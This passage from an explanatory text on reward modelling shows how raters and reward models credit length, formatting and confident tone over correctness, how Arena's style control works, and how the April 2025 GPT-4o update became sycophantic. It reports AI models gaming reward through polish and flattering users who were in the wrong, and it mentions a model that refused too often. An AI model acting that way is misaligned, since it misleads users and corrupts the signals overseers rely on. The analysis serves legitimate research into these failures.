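Steyvers and colleagues had three models answer multiple-choice or trivia questions and then write nine versions of each answer. Each version had a long explanation, a short one or none, and was worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. Versions without an explanation gave only the answer and the level of confidence, in about nine words. Each of 179 people saw 40 questions, with one version of the answer to each, and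 estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Because different people saw different versions for the same question, the researchers could compare explanations while the answer stayed the same.

People were more confident after a long explanation than after a short one, and more confident after a short one than after none. They were also much more confident when the explanation expressed more certainty. To see whether the extra text helped, Steyvers and colleagues calculated how often a person gave a correct answer a higher probability than a wrong one. Guessing would achieve 50%. People achieved 54% with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, a difference too small to be reliable, so length had raised their confidence in both right and wrong answers.

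So b is greater than zero, at least for these readers. People treat length as evidence of correctness, and in this experiment it was poor evidence. The experiment doesn't measure s, because nobody asked the participants which explanation they preferred. Lengthening an explanation also adds claims, so it changes more than style. An expert might have spotted a mistake in the additional reasoning, but these participants mostly lacked the relevant knowledge. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they changed it, they were right less often than the model.

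An experiment could measure s by telling raters which answers are correct before they choose. If raters still preferred longer answers, it could not be because they believed longer answers were more likely to be right.

Tone can be a better cue than length if it reflects how likely the answer is to be right. The models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones far better than people did after reading the models' usual explanations. Steyvers and colleagues therefore looked only at cases in which the stated certainty happened to match the internal probability, so that the wording was uncertain when the answer was likely to be wrong. In those cases people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate.

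## Pairs in which both answers are correct

Steyvers and colleagues found that readers trusted the same answer more when its explanation was longer. Raters face a similar comparison when a model answers a question correctly twice. If they have to pick one, their choice can't depend on correctness, but it may depend on length, layout, tone or a clearer explanation, and the reward model still learns from it.

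### What each pair teaches

Suppose that a reward model can respond to only two features of a response: whether it is correct (1 or 0) and how polished it is, with one unit for numbered steps, say, and another for a bold final answer. Its score is

r = (correctness weight × correct) + (style weight × polish)

The style weight measures the whole effect of polish on raters' choices, whether raters like polish for itself or take it as evidence that the answer is correct.

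Training adjusts both weights after each recorded choice. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the adjustments are proportional to these gradients:

correctness weight: (1 − P) × (correctness of the chosen response − correctness of the rejected one)

style weight: (1 − P) × (polish of the chosen response − polish of the rejected one)

Here P is the probability that the current weights gave to the rater's choice. If both answers are correct, the difference in correctness is 1 − 1 = 0, so the correctness weight doesn't change, whichever answer the rater picked. The whole adjustment goes to the style weight. The same happens when both answers are wrong.

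Pairs in which both answers are correct become more common as models improve. If a model is right with probability a, and its two answers are independent, both are right in a fraction a² of pairs and exactly one is right in a fraction 2a(1 − a).

| Model's accuracy | Both right | One right, one wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 99% | 98% | 2% | 0.01% |

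Assuming independence overstates the share of pairs that differ in correctness, because some questions are harder than others. For example, if a model reaches 90% accuracy by always getting four-fifths of its questions right and getting the rest right half the time, only 10% of its pairs differ in correctness.

Pairs in which both answers are correct don't push the correctness weight down. If 90% of answers are correct, about 1,800 of 10,000 pairs still have one correct and one incorrect answer, which is plenty for estimating one number. But a real reward model has to work out from the text which response is correct, and what makes an answer correct in arithmetic has little to do with what makes one correct in law. Bold type looks the same in both subjects, so the model can learn about it from pairs in every subject. The gradient argument is exact for the two-weight model but only a rough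 guide to a large network, in which pairs that differ only in style can also change how the network represents everything else.

### How polish can outweigh correctness

The numbers in this example are invented. Raters prefer the more polished of two equally correct answers 65% of the time when they differ by one unit of polish. They prefer the correct one of two equally polished answers 75% of the time. Turning the Bradley-Terry formula around gives the weights:

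style weight = ln(0.65/0.35) ≈ 0.62 per unit

correctness weight = ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10

A wrong answer with two more units of polish than a plain correct answer scores 2 × 0.62 − 1.10 = 0.14 higher, so raters prefer it about 53% of the time. These raters give correctness more weight than one unit of polish, but about 1.8 units make up for a wrong answer.

With β at 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the ideal trained model would write the polished wrong answer about four times as often as the plain correct one. It would write a polished correct answer far more often than either, because that answer is rewarded for both polish and correctness. In practice, though, the model learns only from the responses it writes during training. On a question it almost never gets right, adding polish may be the only way it learns to get a higher reward.

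### Reward models that learned the format

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested the argument almost directly in *From Lists to Emojis*. They removed every pair containing lists or bold text from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs that differed only in formatting. They made these pairs by stripping the lists or bold type from a response, and labeled the formatted version as preferred. They then tested the resulting reward models on 200 pairs per format that also differed only in formatting. A model with no preference would choose the formatted version about 50% of the time.

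| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Chooses the version with a list | Chooses the version with bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is about a hundred, but the added labels were unanimous. With a 65-to-35 split, the style weight settles at 0.62. If the formatted version always wins, no finite weight fits perfectly, so training keeps raising it. It would probably take many more pairs with real raters' milder preferences to have the same effect.

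Language models trained against these reward models used more bold text and lists, even with the reward model trained without formatted pairs. Methods that kept scoring fresh responses from the model during training increased formatting more than a single round of training on a fixed set did. Zhang and colleagues explain this by noting that a model can change its format much more easily than improve its content.

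Reward models trained on ordinary preference data show some of the same habits. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery or excessive agreement (sycophancy), and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote one answer to each of 100 questions to strengthen the feature, then rewrote the result to weaken it again. Both versions in a pair were therefore rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting would be similar. Three people judged each pair, and the paper compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models and three commercial chatbots acting as judges.

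Across the features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. Part of that may come from the scoring, because people could answer "tie" and the published formula counts anything other than a majority for the strengthened version as a vote against it. The differences between features are still informative. The models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15% for structure, where they preferred lists about as often as people did.

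Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked at 2,500 of the pairs that had trained these reward models. When only one response in a pair had list formatting, that response was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, but the reward models favored jargon much more strongly than people did. The training pairs also differed in many other ways, so 65.5% isn't a pure measure of how much people like lists. But the jargon result suggests that a reward model can turn a slight imbalance in its training data into a strong preference.

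Some newer reward models don't favor longer answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on grade-school math problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer and a padded version of the correct answer, averaging 184, 171 and 477 words respectively. The oldest model was at chance when the correct answer was short and did much better when it was padded, which is the classic preference for length. Several recent, highly ranked models chose the correct answer less often when it was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

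Expressed confidence affected the reward models more uniformly. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same wrong answer with it.

### Tests that set correctness against style

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) wrote correct and incorrect responses to the same prompts in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. They compared every correct version with every incorrect one. Their example is a one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead. One reward model gave 4.48 to the correct sentence, 4.47 to a version that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement", and 4.66 to a version with the same mistake and an extra clause at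 the end.

The reward model with the best overall result followed a pattern close to that of the invented example:

| Comparison | Best reward model, correct answer scores higher | Invented example, correct answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer has the richer style | 89.0% | 91% |
| Both have the same style | 74.7% | 75% |
| Wrong answer has the richer style | 46.6% | 47% |

The two columns measure slightly different things, since a test counts which response gets the higher score, while the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that a rater will choose a response. When the wrong answer had the richer style, the best model was right only 28.4% of the time in math and 30.7% in code. But one of the 20 highest-scoring models did better when the wrong answer had the richer style (69.4%) than when the correct one did (57.5%).

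Style and substance are hard to separate in this test. In the chat questions, concise correct answers averaged 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), while detailed, formatted wrong answers averaged 489. The longer answers make many more claims, some of them presumably true and useful. The results are also two years old, and the later models that Fein and colleagues tested often err by favoring shorter answers.

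Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used naturally occurring errors in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, because planted ones may look different. They sampled 32 responses per prompt from one model, checked them automatically, and paired right responses with wrong ones. The best reward model picked the right response 69% of the time. A baseline that used only verbosity picked it 46% of the time, and only 31% on a set of programming problems. In lens model terms, length had almost no validity as a cue to correctness here, and on the programming problems it usually indicated the wrong response.

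Frick and colleagues dropped prompts that the model always got right, because no reward model could do better than a random pick on them. They also tested reward models on 16,038 votes from ordinary users and excluded ties from the accuracy calculation. Both exclusions make sense for measuring accuracy, but they remove many of the cases in which a reward model has no good reason to prefer either response.

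*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has a category for such cases, called Ties, with 102 questions that have several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring right answers. A reward model trained on the judgments of the raters in the invented example would fail this test, because two right answers that differ by two units of polish would differ in score by 1.24, while correctness adds only 1.10.

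In Malik and colleagues' results, the reward model with the highest overall average scored 81.2 on Ties, while several lower-ranked models scored about 90. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties category because it doesn't fit an evaluation with one right response and three wrong ones.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest change is to let raters call a tie. Suppose they do so for 60% of equally correct pairs and split 65 to 35 in favor of the more polished response on the rest, and training counts a tie as half a win for each response. The more polished response then wins 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.65 = 56% of the time. If these pairs set the style weight, that weight falls from 0.62 to about 0.24, and the polished wrong answer beats the plain correct one 35% of the time instead of 53%.

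But a tie doesn't show what makes an answer correct. It can also mean that the rater couldn't tell, which is why the van game offered "same" and "can't tell" as separate choices. If raters call a tie because they missed an error, the weight on correctness falls too.

Developers could instead discard pairs that are equal in correctness, but they would have to identify those pairs and, at 90% accuracy, would lose up to 82% of the data. In the two-weight model, this would not change the style weight, because the remaining pairs still differ in polish and come from the same raters. It would only make the estimate of that weight less precise.

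Zhang and colleagues tried a related filter that deleted all pairs containing bold text or lists. The reward model's preference for either format almost disappeared, but the filter removed 57% of the pairs. Accuracy on a standard test fell from 98.3% to 92.2% for easy chat questions and from 83.1% to 75.5% for safety.

Choosing pairs that differ in correctness uses the raters' or checker's time more efficiently. With 32 samples per prompt, as Frick and colleagues had, a model that is right 90% of the time on a question will produce at least one wrong answer about 97% of the time. At 99% accuracy, that drops to about 27%. The method requires a way to check answers, which a developer could instead use directly as a verifiable reward. It helps little with open-ended requests, where preference rewards matter most.

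Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response showed a given feature, such as jargon, and rewrote the rejected one to include it, so that the reward model would learn that the feature doesn't make a response better. The reward models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% overall, mostly because of improvements on vagueness and jargon. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had favored lists about as much as people did, so training them against lists made them worse at predicting people's choices.

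Length penalties, which subtract a fixed amount from the score for each unit of length, carry the same risk. If the polish in the invented example is all length, a penalty of 0.62 per unit cancels the style weight. With a penalty of 1.2, a correct answer that is two units longer than a wrong one wins only 48% of the time. A single penalty also applies equally to padding and to steps the reader needs. Fein and colleagues point out that developers usually fit such corrections to data pooled across all prompts, so the corrections may not remove the effect of length among several answers to the same prompt.

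Their own correction changes the reward model's internal activations. They averaged the activations separately for padded and concise correct answers, took the difference between the two averages as a "length" direction, and removed it. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to a math problem, the correction raised average accuracy across the five models from 62.1% to 62.8%. The average score on *RewardBench 2* fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The correction therefore removed much of the link between length and reward with only small changes in accuracy and benchmark score.

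Some reward models write out a judgment before they choose, so their reasons can be checked. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user has frozen during a presentation. One reply is sympathetic and uses bullet points, and the other is a clinical paragraph about anxiety. A reward model that prefers the sympathetic reply because of its bullet points makes the right choice for a poor reason.

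One study compared two graders with nearly the same accuracy on a set of human preferences, 74.7% and 74.1%. When the first grader chose correctly, its reasons didn't match a reference explanation 59% of the time, compared with 40% for the second. A language model trained with the first grader got much worse on other tests, while one trained with the second kept improving.

Lai and colleagues then trained two graders, one larger than the other, with a reward that required both the right choice and matching reasons. The larger grader gave mismatched reasons 29.2% of the time, compared with 46.9% for a grader rewarded only for its choices. A language model trained with the larger grader averaged 61.7 across eight tests, compared with 59.4 for one trained with the choices-only grader and 53.9 before training. The smaller grader also improved the average, but its language model scored 26.9 on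 a test of following precise instructions, compared with 30.3 for the version trained on choices alone and 32.0 before training.

This method needs a reference explanation for every training pair and a second large model to compare each judgment with it. When raters had recorded only their choice, another language model wrote the reference after seeing which response won. If a rater had chosen the sympathetic reply for its bullet points, the reference would still give a better reason. Training on such references makes the grader's stated reasons more sensible than the raters' may have been. That could be an improvement, but the result is no longer only a record of human preference.

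### When style should decide

Developers might reply that a preference between two correct answers needs no correction. If both responses give the right number of buses, a reward model should prefer the one the teacher can follow more easily, because it is the better response. In the presentation example, sympathy is part of the tone, but it is also most of what the user needed.

The evidence supports this reply for some features more than others. People and reward models largely agreed about lists, so a model that learns to use them is giving readers something they like. But the reward models favored vagueness and jargon much more than people did. Raters who don't know that both answers are correct may also choose the polished one because it seems more likely to be correct.

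Fein and colleagues don't aim for a reward model that ignores length altogether. They want one that doesn't choose a wrong answer because of length. In the two-weight model, this means that style may separate correct answers as long as

correctness weight > style weight × largest difference in polish

The Ties test in *RewardBench 2* checks much the same thing. In the invented example, the condition fails when answers differ by two units of polish, because 1.10 is less than 2 × 0.62. A developer could meet it by suppressing style or by finding raters who are better at recognizing correct answers. If raters chose the correct one of two equally polished answers 95% of the time instead of 75%, the correctness weight would be about 2.94. The polished wrong answer would then win only 15% of the time, even though the raters liked polish as much as before.

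## Chatbot Arena and the attempt to subtract style

The two-weight model can separate correctness from polish because the example states which answers are correct. Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models by its visitors' votes, attempts a similar separation without knowing which answers are correct. By its own account, it grew out of a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company called LMArena and is now called Arena.

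### From votes to a ranking

A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count toward the ranking.

The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, but each score belongs to a model instead of a single response:

P(X beats Y) = logistic(strength of X − strength of Y)

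If X wins 60% of its votes against Y, that pair alone puts X's score about 0.4 above Y's. The site fits the scores to all the pairings at once, so it can also rank two models that have never been paired.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group that ran the site at the time, introduced "style control", which adds four more variables to the regression:

P(X beats Y) = logistic(strength of X − strength of Y + Σ style weight × style difference)

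The style variables are length in tokens and the numbers of headings, lists and bold elements. For each one, the style difference is X's count minus Y's, divided by the sum of the two counts and then put on a common scale. Before scaling, the difference is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens.

| Variables included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
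| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Layout only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Between two equally strong models, an answer with one extra unit of length has a 56% chance of winning, and an answer with one extra unit of lists has about a 51% chance. Adding length to the regression reduces the weight for lists by almost three-quarters. Longer answers presumably tend to contain more lists, so when the regression omits length, the weight for lists includes part of length's effect.

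The adjustment moved some models a long way. Several could share a rank at the time.

| Model | Overall rank | Rank on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |

LMSYS announced that Llama 3.1 405B had risen substantially too, though its overall rank didn't change.

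GPT-4o mini's original rank had surprised people because the model was small and cheap. In Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, Lambert looked through its battles with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and noticed that GPT-4o mini used a lot of lists and line breaks, while Claude refused slightly too many requests. Style control adjusts for the lists but not for the refusals, so votes lost by refusing still count against a model in the adjusted ranking.

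### How the site ranks models now

Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. The text ranking appears to use it by default. In August 2025, Arena decided to make the ranking without style control the default for search, because style affected votes differently there (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). Arena also gives more weight to battles between models that appear less often, and shows the range of ranks that each model's confidence interval allows.

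In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into battles. In these votes, the answer on the left had an advantage, and so did models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a variable for each advantage. Position is an easy case for this method because being on the left doesn't make an answer better, whereas headings sometimes do.

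Since June 2026, a separate ranking for agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, has used behavioral signals such as whether users download a file or try again. These signals come closer to the consequences that Silver and Sutton want rewards to depend on, although a user can download a file that is wrong. They can also mislead. Until September, one measure gave credit to a model that fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, but none to a model that made no mistake.

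### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released the weights of its model Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025. A version called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" ranked second on Chatbot Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* pointed out that this version was optimized for conversation and was not the one people could download. Chatbot Arena's rules did not expressly forbid customized models, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted, and Meta had labeled the model experimental.

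LMArena responded on April 8 that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). It published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, promised stricter rules, and added the released version to the site. Three days later, a user reported that the released version ranked 32nd, in a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

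Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) used the published battles to measure how the two versions differed. In *Feedback Forensics*, they gave the released version the same prompts and had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge which response in each pair showed more of a given trait. They report a "strength" from −1 to 1, which here is roughly the share of pairs in which the experimental version showed more of the trait, minus the share in which the released version did.

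| Trait | Strength in the experimental version |
|---|---|
| Longer | 0.97 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.96 |
| More enthusiastic | 0.95 |
| Engages more with the user | 0.95 |
| More formal | −0.37 |
| Follows the requested format more strictly | −0.14 |

The experimental version was therefore longer in nearly every pair. Differences this large make it hard to believe that style had little to do with the fall from 2nd to 32nd. But style may not account for the whole fall, because the customization may have changed the content as well.

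The 2024 variables would adjust for the extra length and bold type but not for the enthusiasm. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes an extended version that the site tried that same month, which added the number of emojis and a five-step scale of sentiment from very negative to very positive. Voters' liking for the experimental model was still visible months later when no adjustment was made. In an example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which applies the ordinary formula to votes released in July 2025, the model ranks ninth.

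Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires a company that wants a public score shortly before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the tested model until it can test the released one.

Companies may still test several unreleased variants anonymously. A company that tests ten and releases the voters' favorite has selected for voters' tastes, including their taste in style, even if it never trains on a vote. Arena marks the released model's score as preliminary until the model has enough new votes. Those votes correct for luck in the first score but don't remove the effect of this selection.

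### Which traits different raters reward

Findeis and colleagues also used their method to compare traits with people's choices. Here, strength measures how often, beyond chance, people preferred the response with more of the trait. In 10,000 Arena conversations from the summer of 2024, the traits most strongly associated with winning were structured formatting (0.17), length (0.16) and factual correctness (0.11), followed by examples and confident statements (0.10 each). Admitting limits or uncertainty was weakly associated with losing (−0.05). The correctness figure relies on Gemini's judgment, since nobody checked the facts.

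Voters tended to favor length and formatting, which were two of the largest differences between the Maverick versions. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that voters chose a response because of its formatting.

Findeis and colleagues compared groups of raters using MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs in which two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged each pair. The two figures for each human group come from separate sets of judgments.

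| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |
| More formal | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |

Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts may use simpler rules of thumb than experts, and that the AI judge may use even simpler ones. But the association between length and preference is only about a sixth weaker for experts than for non-experts. If people favored long answers only because they couldn't judge the content, expertise would probably make a bigger difference. The experts may also have used length as a shortcut, or the longer answers may have been better.

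The groups judged the same pairs, so their figures can be compared with each other, but not with the Arena figures, which come from different prompts and models. In PRISM, people also favored longer and more confident answers, but preferred politer and less casual language than Arena voters did.

### Three roles for style

Suppose teachers ask models X and Y to plan the buses for a school trip. X's answers have one more unit of style than Y's, and X wins 69% of the votes, a lead of 0.8 in log-odds. The site has estimated a style weight of 0.5 from its other battles. X's adjusted lead is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, equivalent to 57% of the votes.

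In one version of the story, X is slightly better at arithmetic, which is worth 0.3. It also uses a lot of bold type, which voters enjoy but which doesn't improve the plan. Style is then a confounder, because it accompanies the better arithmetic and wins votes for a separate reason. Subtracting the effect of style leaves 0.3, the value of the arithmetic. That is X's whole advantage in quality, unless the enjoyment itself counts as quality, as it might with tone.

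Now suppose X lists each bus with its passengers on a separate line, while Y puts the same facts in a dense paragraph. Teachers make fewer booking mistakes with the list. Layout is a mediator here, because it is one of the ways X's ability becomes useful to the teacher. X's answers really are better by 0.8, and the adjustment removes 0.5 of that.

Or suppose the teacher had asked for a numbered checklist to give the drivers, and only X wrote one. The list is then part of the answer's quality, so the adjustment again removes 0.5 of a real advantage.

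The votes and the one-unit difference in style are the same in all three cases, so the regression gives 0.3 for each. The site's operators can't tell from these data which case applies.

The style weight may be wrong if the regression omits a confounder. LMSYS acknowledged that a step-by-step explanation could make an answer both longer and better. Suppose each extra unit of length adds 0.2 to an answer's score because voters like length, and also comes with better reasoning that adds 0.3 on average. If the regression doesn't measure reasoning, it gives length a weight of 0.5, and subtracting the effect of length also removes the value of the reasoning. The weight for lists had the same problem before LMSYS added length to the regression.

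### Whether to adjust at all

The case for style control is that it estimates which model voters would prefer if the models' answers had the same length and layout. That is often what a developer choosing a model wants to know. A developer can tell a terse model to use headings, but can't improve its arithmetic that way. The adjustment also makes it harder to climb the ranking with formatting alone, and anyone who disagrees with it can look at the unadjusted ranking.

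The argument against subtracting style is that people use answers with the style included. Findeis and colleagues argue that how a response is written matters to users as well as what it says, and they measure style instead of trying to remove it. Some PRISM participants explicitly asked for more detail, and a model that provides it is doing what they want.

Style control also gives companies an incentive to shorten answers. If the weight on length is 0.5, making a model's answers one unit shorter improves its adjusted score as long as the change lowers its score from votes by less than 0.5. The adjusted score can therefore rise even if the answers lose useful detail.

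The organizations that publish these rankings have a commercial interest in them. Arena sells evaluations to model developers, including companies whose models it ranks, and LMArena announced $100 million in seed funding in 2025. The company benefits if people regard votes as a good measure of quality, and style control helps answer a common objection to votes. Scale AI, a data vendor, also uses style control in a competing ranking, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, but because it has a commercial interest too, this is weak evidence that the method is right. However, Arena has published its ranking code and some of its votes, so outsiders can fit the regression with other variables.

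LMSYS hoped to run randomized trials. The site could, for example, show some visitors a bus plan as a list and others the same plan as a paragraph. Because the content would be the same, better reasoning could not explain a preference for the list. But the trial would not show whether visitors merely liked the list or found it useful. Finding out would require checking how many of them went on to book the right number of buses.

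## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and tone as part of the product

As with formatting, people can like the tone of an answer whether or not it helps them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT, after a small group of users had tried the new version and liked it. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic, or too ready to flatter and agree, and OpenAI began to withdraw it four days after the rollout started.

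### What OpenAI changed and what its tests missed

OpenAI published two accounts of the update. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, briefly attributes the "overly supportive but disingenuous" responses to too much attention to "short-term feedback". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training and testing in detail. Willison (2025), who had found the first account thin, compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage.

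OpenAI trains its updates with several reward signals, which cover, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

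The account gives no weights, but invented ones show how this could happen. Suppose a candid reply scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on thumbs feedback, while a flattering reply scores 0.8 and 0.6. If thumbs feedback makes up 10% of the total reward, the candid reply leads by 0.92 to 0.78. If it makes up 40%, the flattering reply leads by 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering reply scores higher overall once thumbs feedback makes up more than a third of the total, so it can lead even when the primary signal has the larger weight.

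A thumbs-up also differs from a pairwise comparison in that the user sees only one response, and often rates it before it has had any results. In its first account, OpenAI conceded that it did not fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. Knox and colleagues had raised the same problem with training on the score of each reply alone.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and so did the trial with a small number of users, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its change in tone and style. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' positive signals, a decision it later called wrong. The rollout ran from Thursday, April 24, to Friday, April 25. On Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions,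 and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI said the updated model had validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment and reports no training run that left out only the reward from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it is unclear how much that reward contributed to the problem. The user trial is more informative, because people who tried the new model preferred it, while the warning came from testers whose job included judging whether a response was what a user should get.

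When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, partly because they missed the older model's warmth. Within days, the company restored access for paying subscribers. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. By then it had added preset personalities, as its first account had promised, and separate controls for qualities such as warmth and enthusiasm. These settings let users ask for a tone directly, so developers don't have to infer which tone they prefer from clicks that also reflect what they thought of the answer.

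### When the tone is what the user asked for

A condolence letter has hardly any result apart from its wording. It has to get the dead person's name right, but a letter with every fact correct and an impersonal tone has failed, so a rater who picks the gentler of two letters is judging the result. In a lesson on fractions for an eight-year-old, patience and simple words keep the child going, and they are also a decent way to treat a child. The audience for a slide deck has a few seconds for each slide, so the layout determines how much they take in. A developer who removed all credit for style would train a model that did these tasks worse.

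The objection is that raters reward how they feel while reading, and the work is often for someone else. Someone who asks for a condolence letter may find it moving, while the widow who receives it finds it insincere. A parent may enjoy a lesson that leaves the child believing that a quarter is bigger than a third. A manager may be pleased with a confident slide deck that then leads the board to approve a budget with the wrong total.

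One way to separate the two is to ask whether the user would still want the tone after learning whether the answer was right and what followed from it. The comparison must hold the content fixed, since anyone would swap a wrong answer for a right one. In the formula for the bus raters, knowing whether the answer is right leaves only s, the value of a feature for its own sake. Learning what followed also corrects mistaken beliefs about whether the tone would help.

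The letter's gentle tone passes if the widow took comfort from it. If she found it false, the sender would wish for a different tone, however moving it had seemed. The kindness in the fractions lesson passes fairly easily, because a parent who discovers that the explanation was wrong wants a correct one delivered just as kindly. The deck's clear layout passes for the same reason. Its confident wording fails, because a manager who learns that the total was wrong wishes the slide had admitted some doubt. The manager wanted confidence only on the assumption that the figures were right, so the confidence was serving as evidence that they were.

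### Friendliness and agreement

A sycophantic model may only add a compliment to an unchanged answer, but it may also tell users they did nothing wrong when they did. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how often this happens by giving 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post they chose, the community had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. In an example described by The Decoder, someone had left trash hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their trash home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable". The researchers used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, so the April update strengthened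 an existing tendency.

Three experiments then measured how people respond. In the first two, each participant imagined being the person in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either took that person's side or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants chatted for eight turns about a real conflict of their own. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

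| Experiment | People | Effect of a sycophantic reply on rated quality | On feeling "in the right" | On willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone also varied | 804 | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, stated source also varied | 801 | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

All effects are in points on a seven-point scale. A reward built from these quality ratings would favor replies that left people surer of themselves and less willing to apologize.

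The first experiment also separates agreement from tone. GPT-4o rewrote each reply to sound like a close friend while keeping the content the same, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in their preprint of the same name. The friendly version had no statistically significant effect on quality ratings, on how right people felt or on their willingness to make amends, whereas the verdict affected all three. These participants mostly rewarded the content of the answer, which was what they wanted to hear. Subtracting friendliness from the reward, as Arena does with length, would therefore have done almost nothing to fix this problem.

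Each participant read only one reply, though, so the experiment could have missed a mild preference that people would show when comparing two tones side by side. There was also no neutral reply. Cheng and colleagues looked for a neutral version, but people often read neutral replies as approval. The quality ratings therefore compare a model that always approves with one that always disapproves, and in the live chat the disapproving model condemned people whether or not they deserved it. Some of the 0.46 points may reflect annoyance at an unfair critic.

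In the second experiment, participants read identical text labeled as written by either a person or an AI, and rated its quality 0.64 points higher when they thought a person had written it. So ratings can depend on beliefs about a response that have no basis in its text. Participants also often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". They seem to have taken the agreement as an honest verdict, so they might stop liking it if they learned that it wasn't. The preprint also suggests this, comparing the model to a confidant whose praise turns out to be insincere.

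The live chat nearly tested this. After giving their ratings, participants learned that the experimenters had assigned the model's stance in advance. If participants had then rated the same conversation again, the difference would have shown how much their first rating depended on taking the model's approval seriously.

### Preferred responses can sound less human

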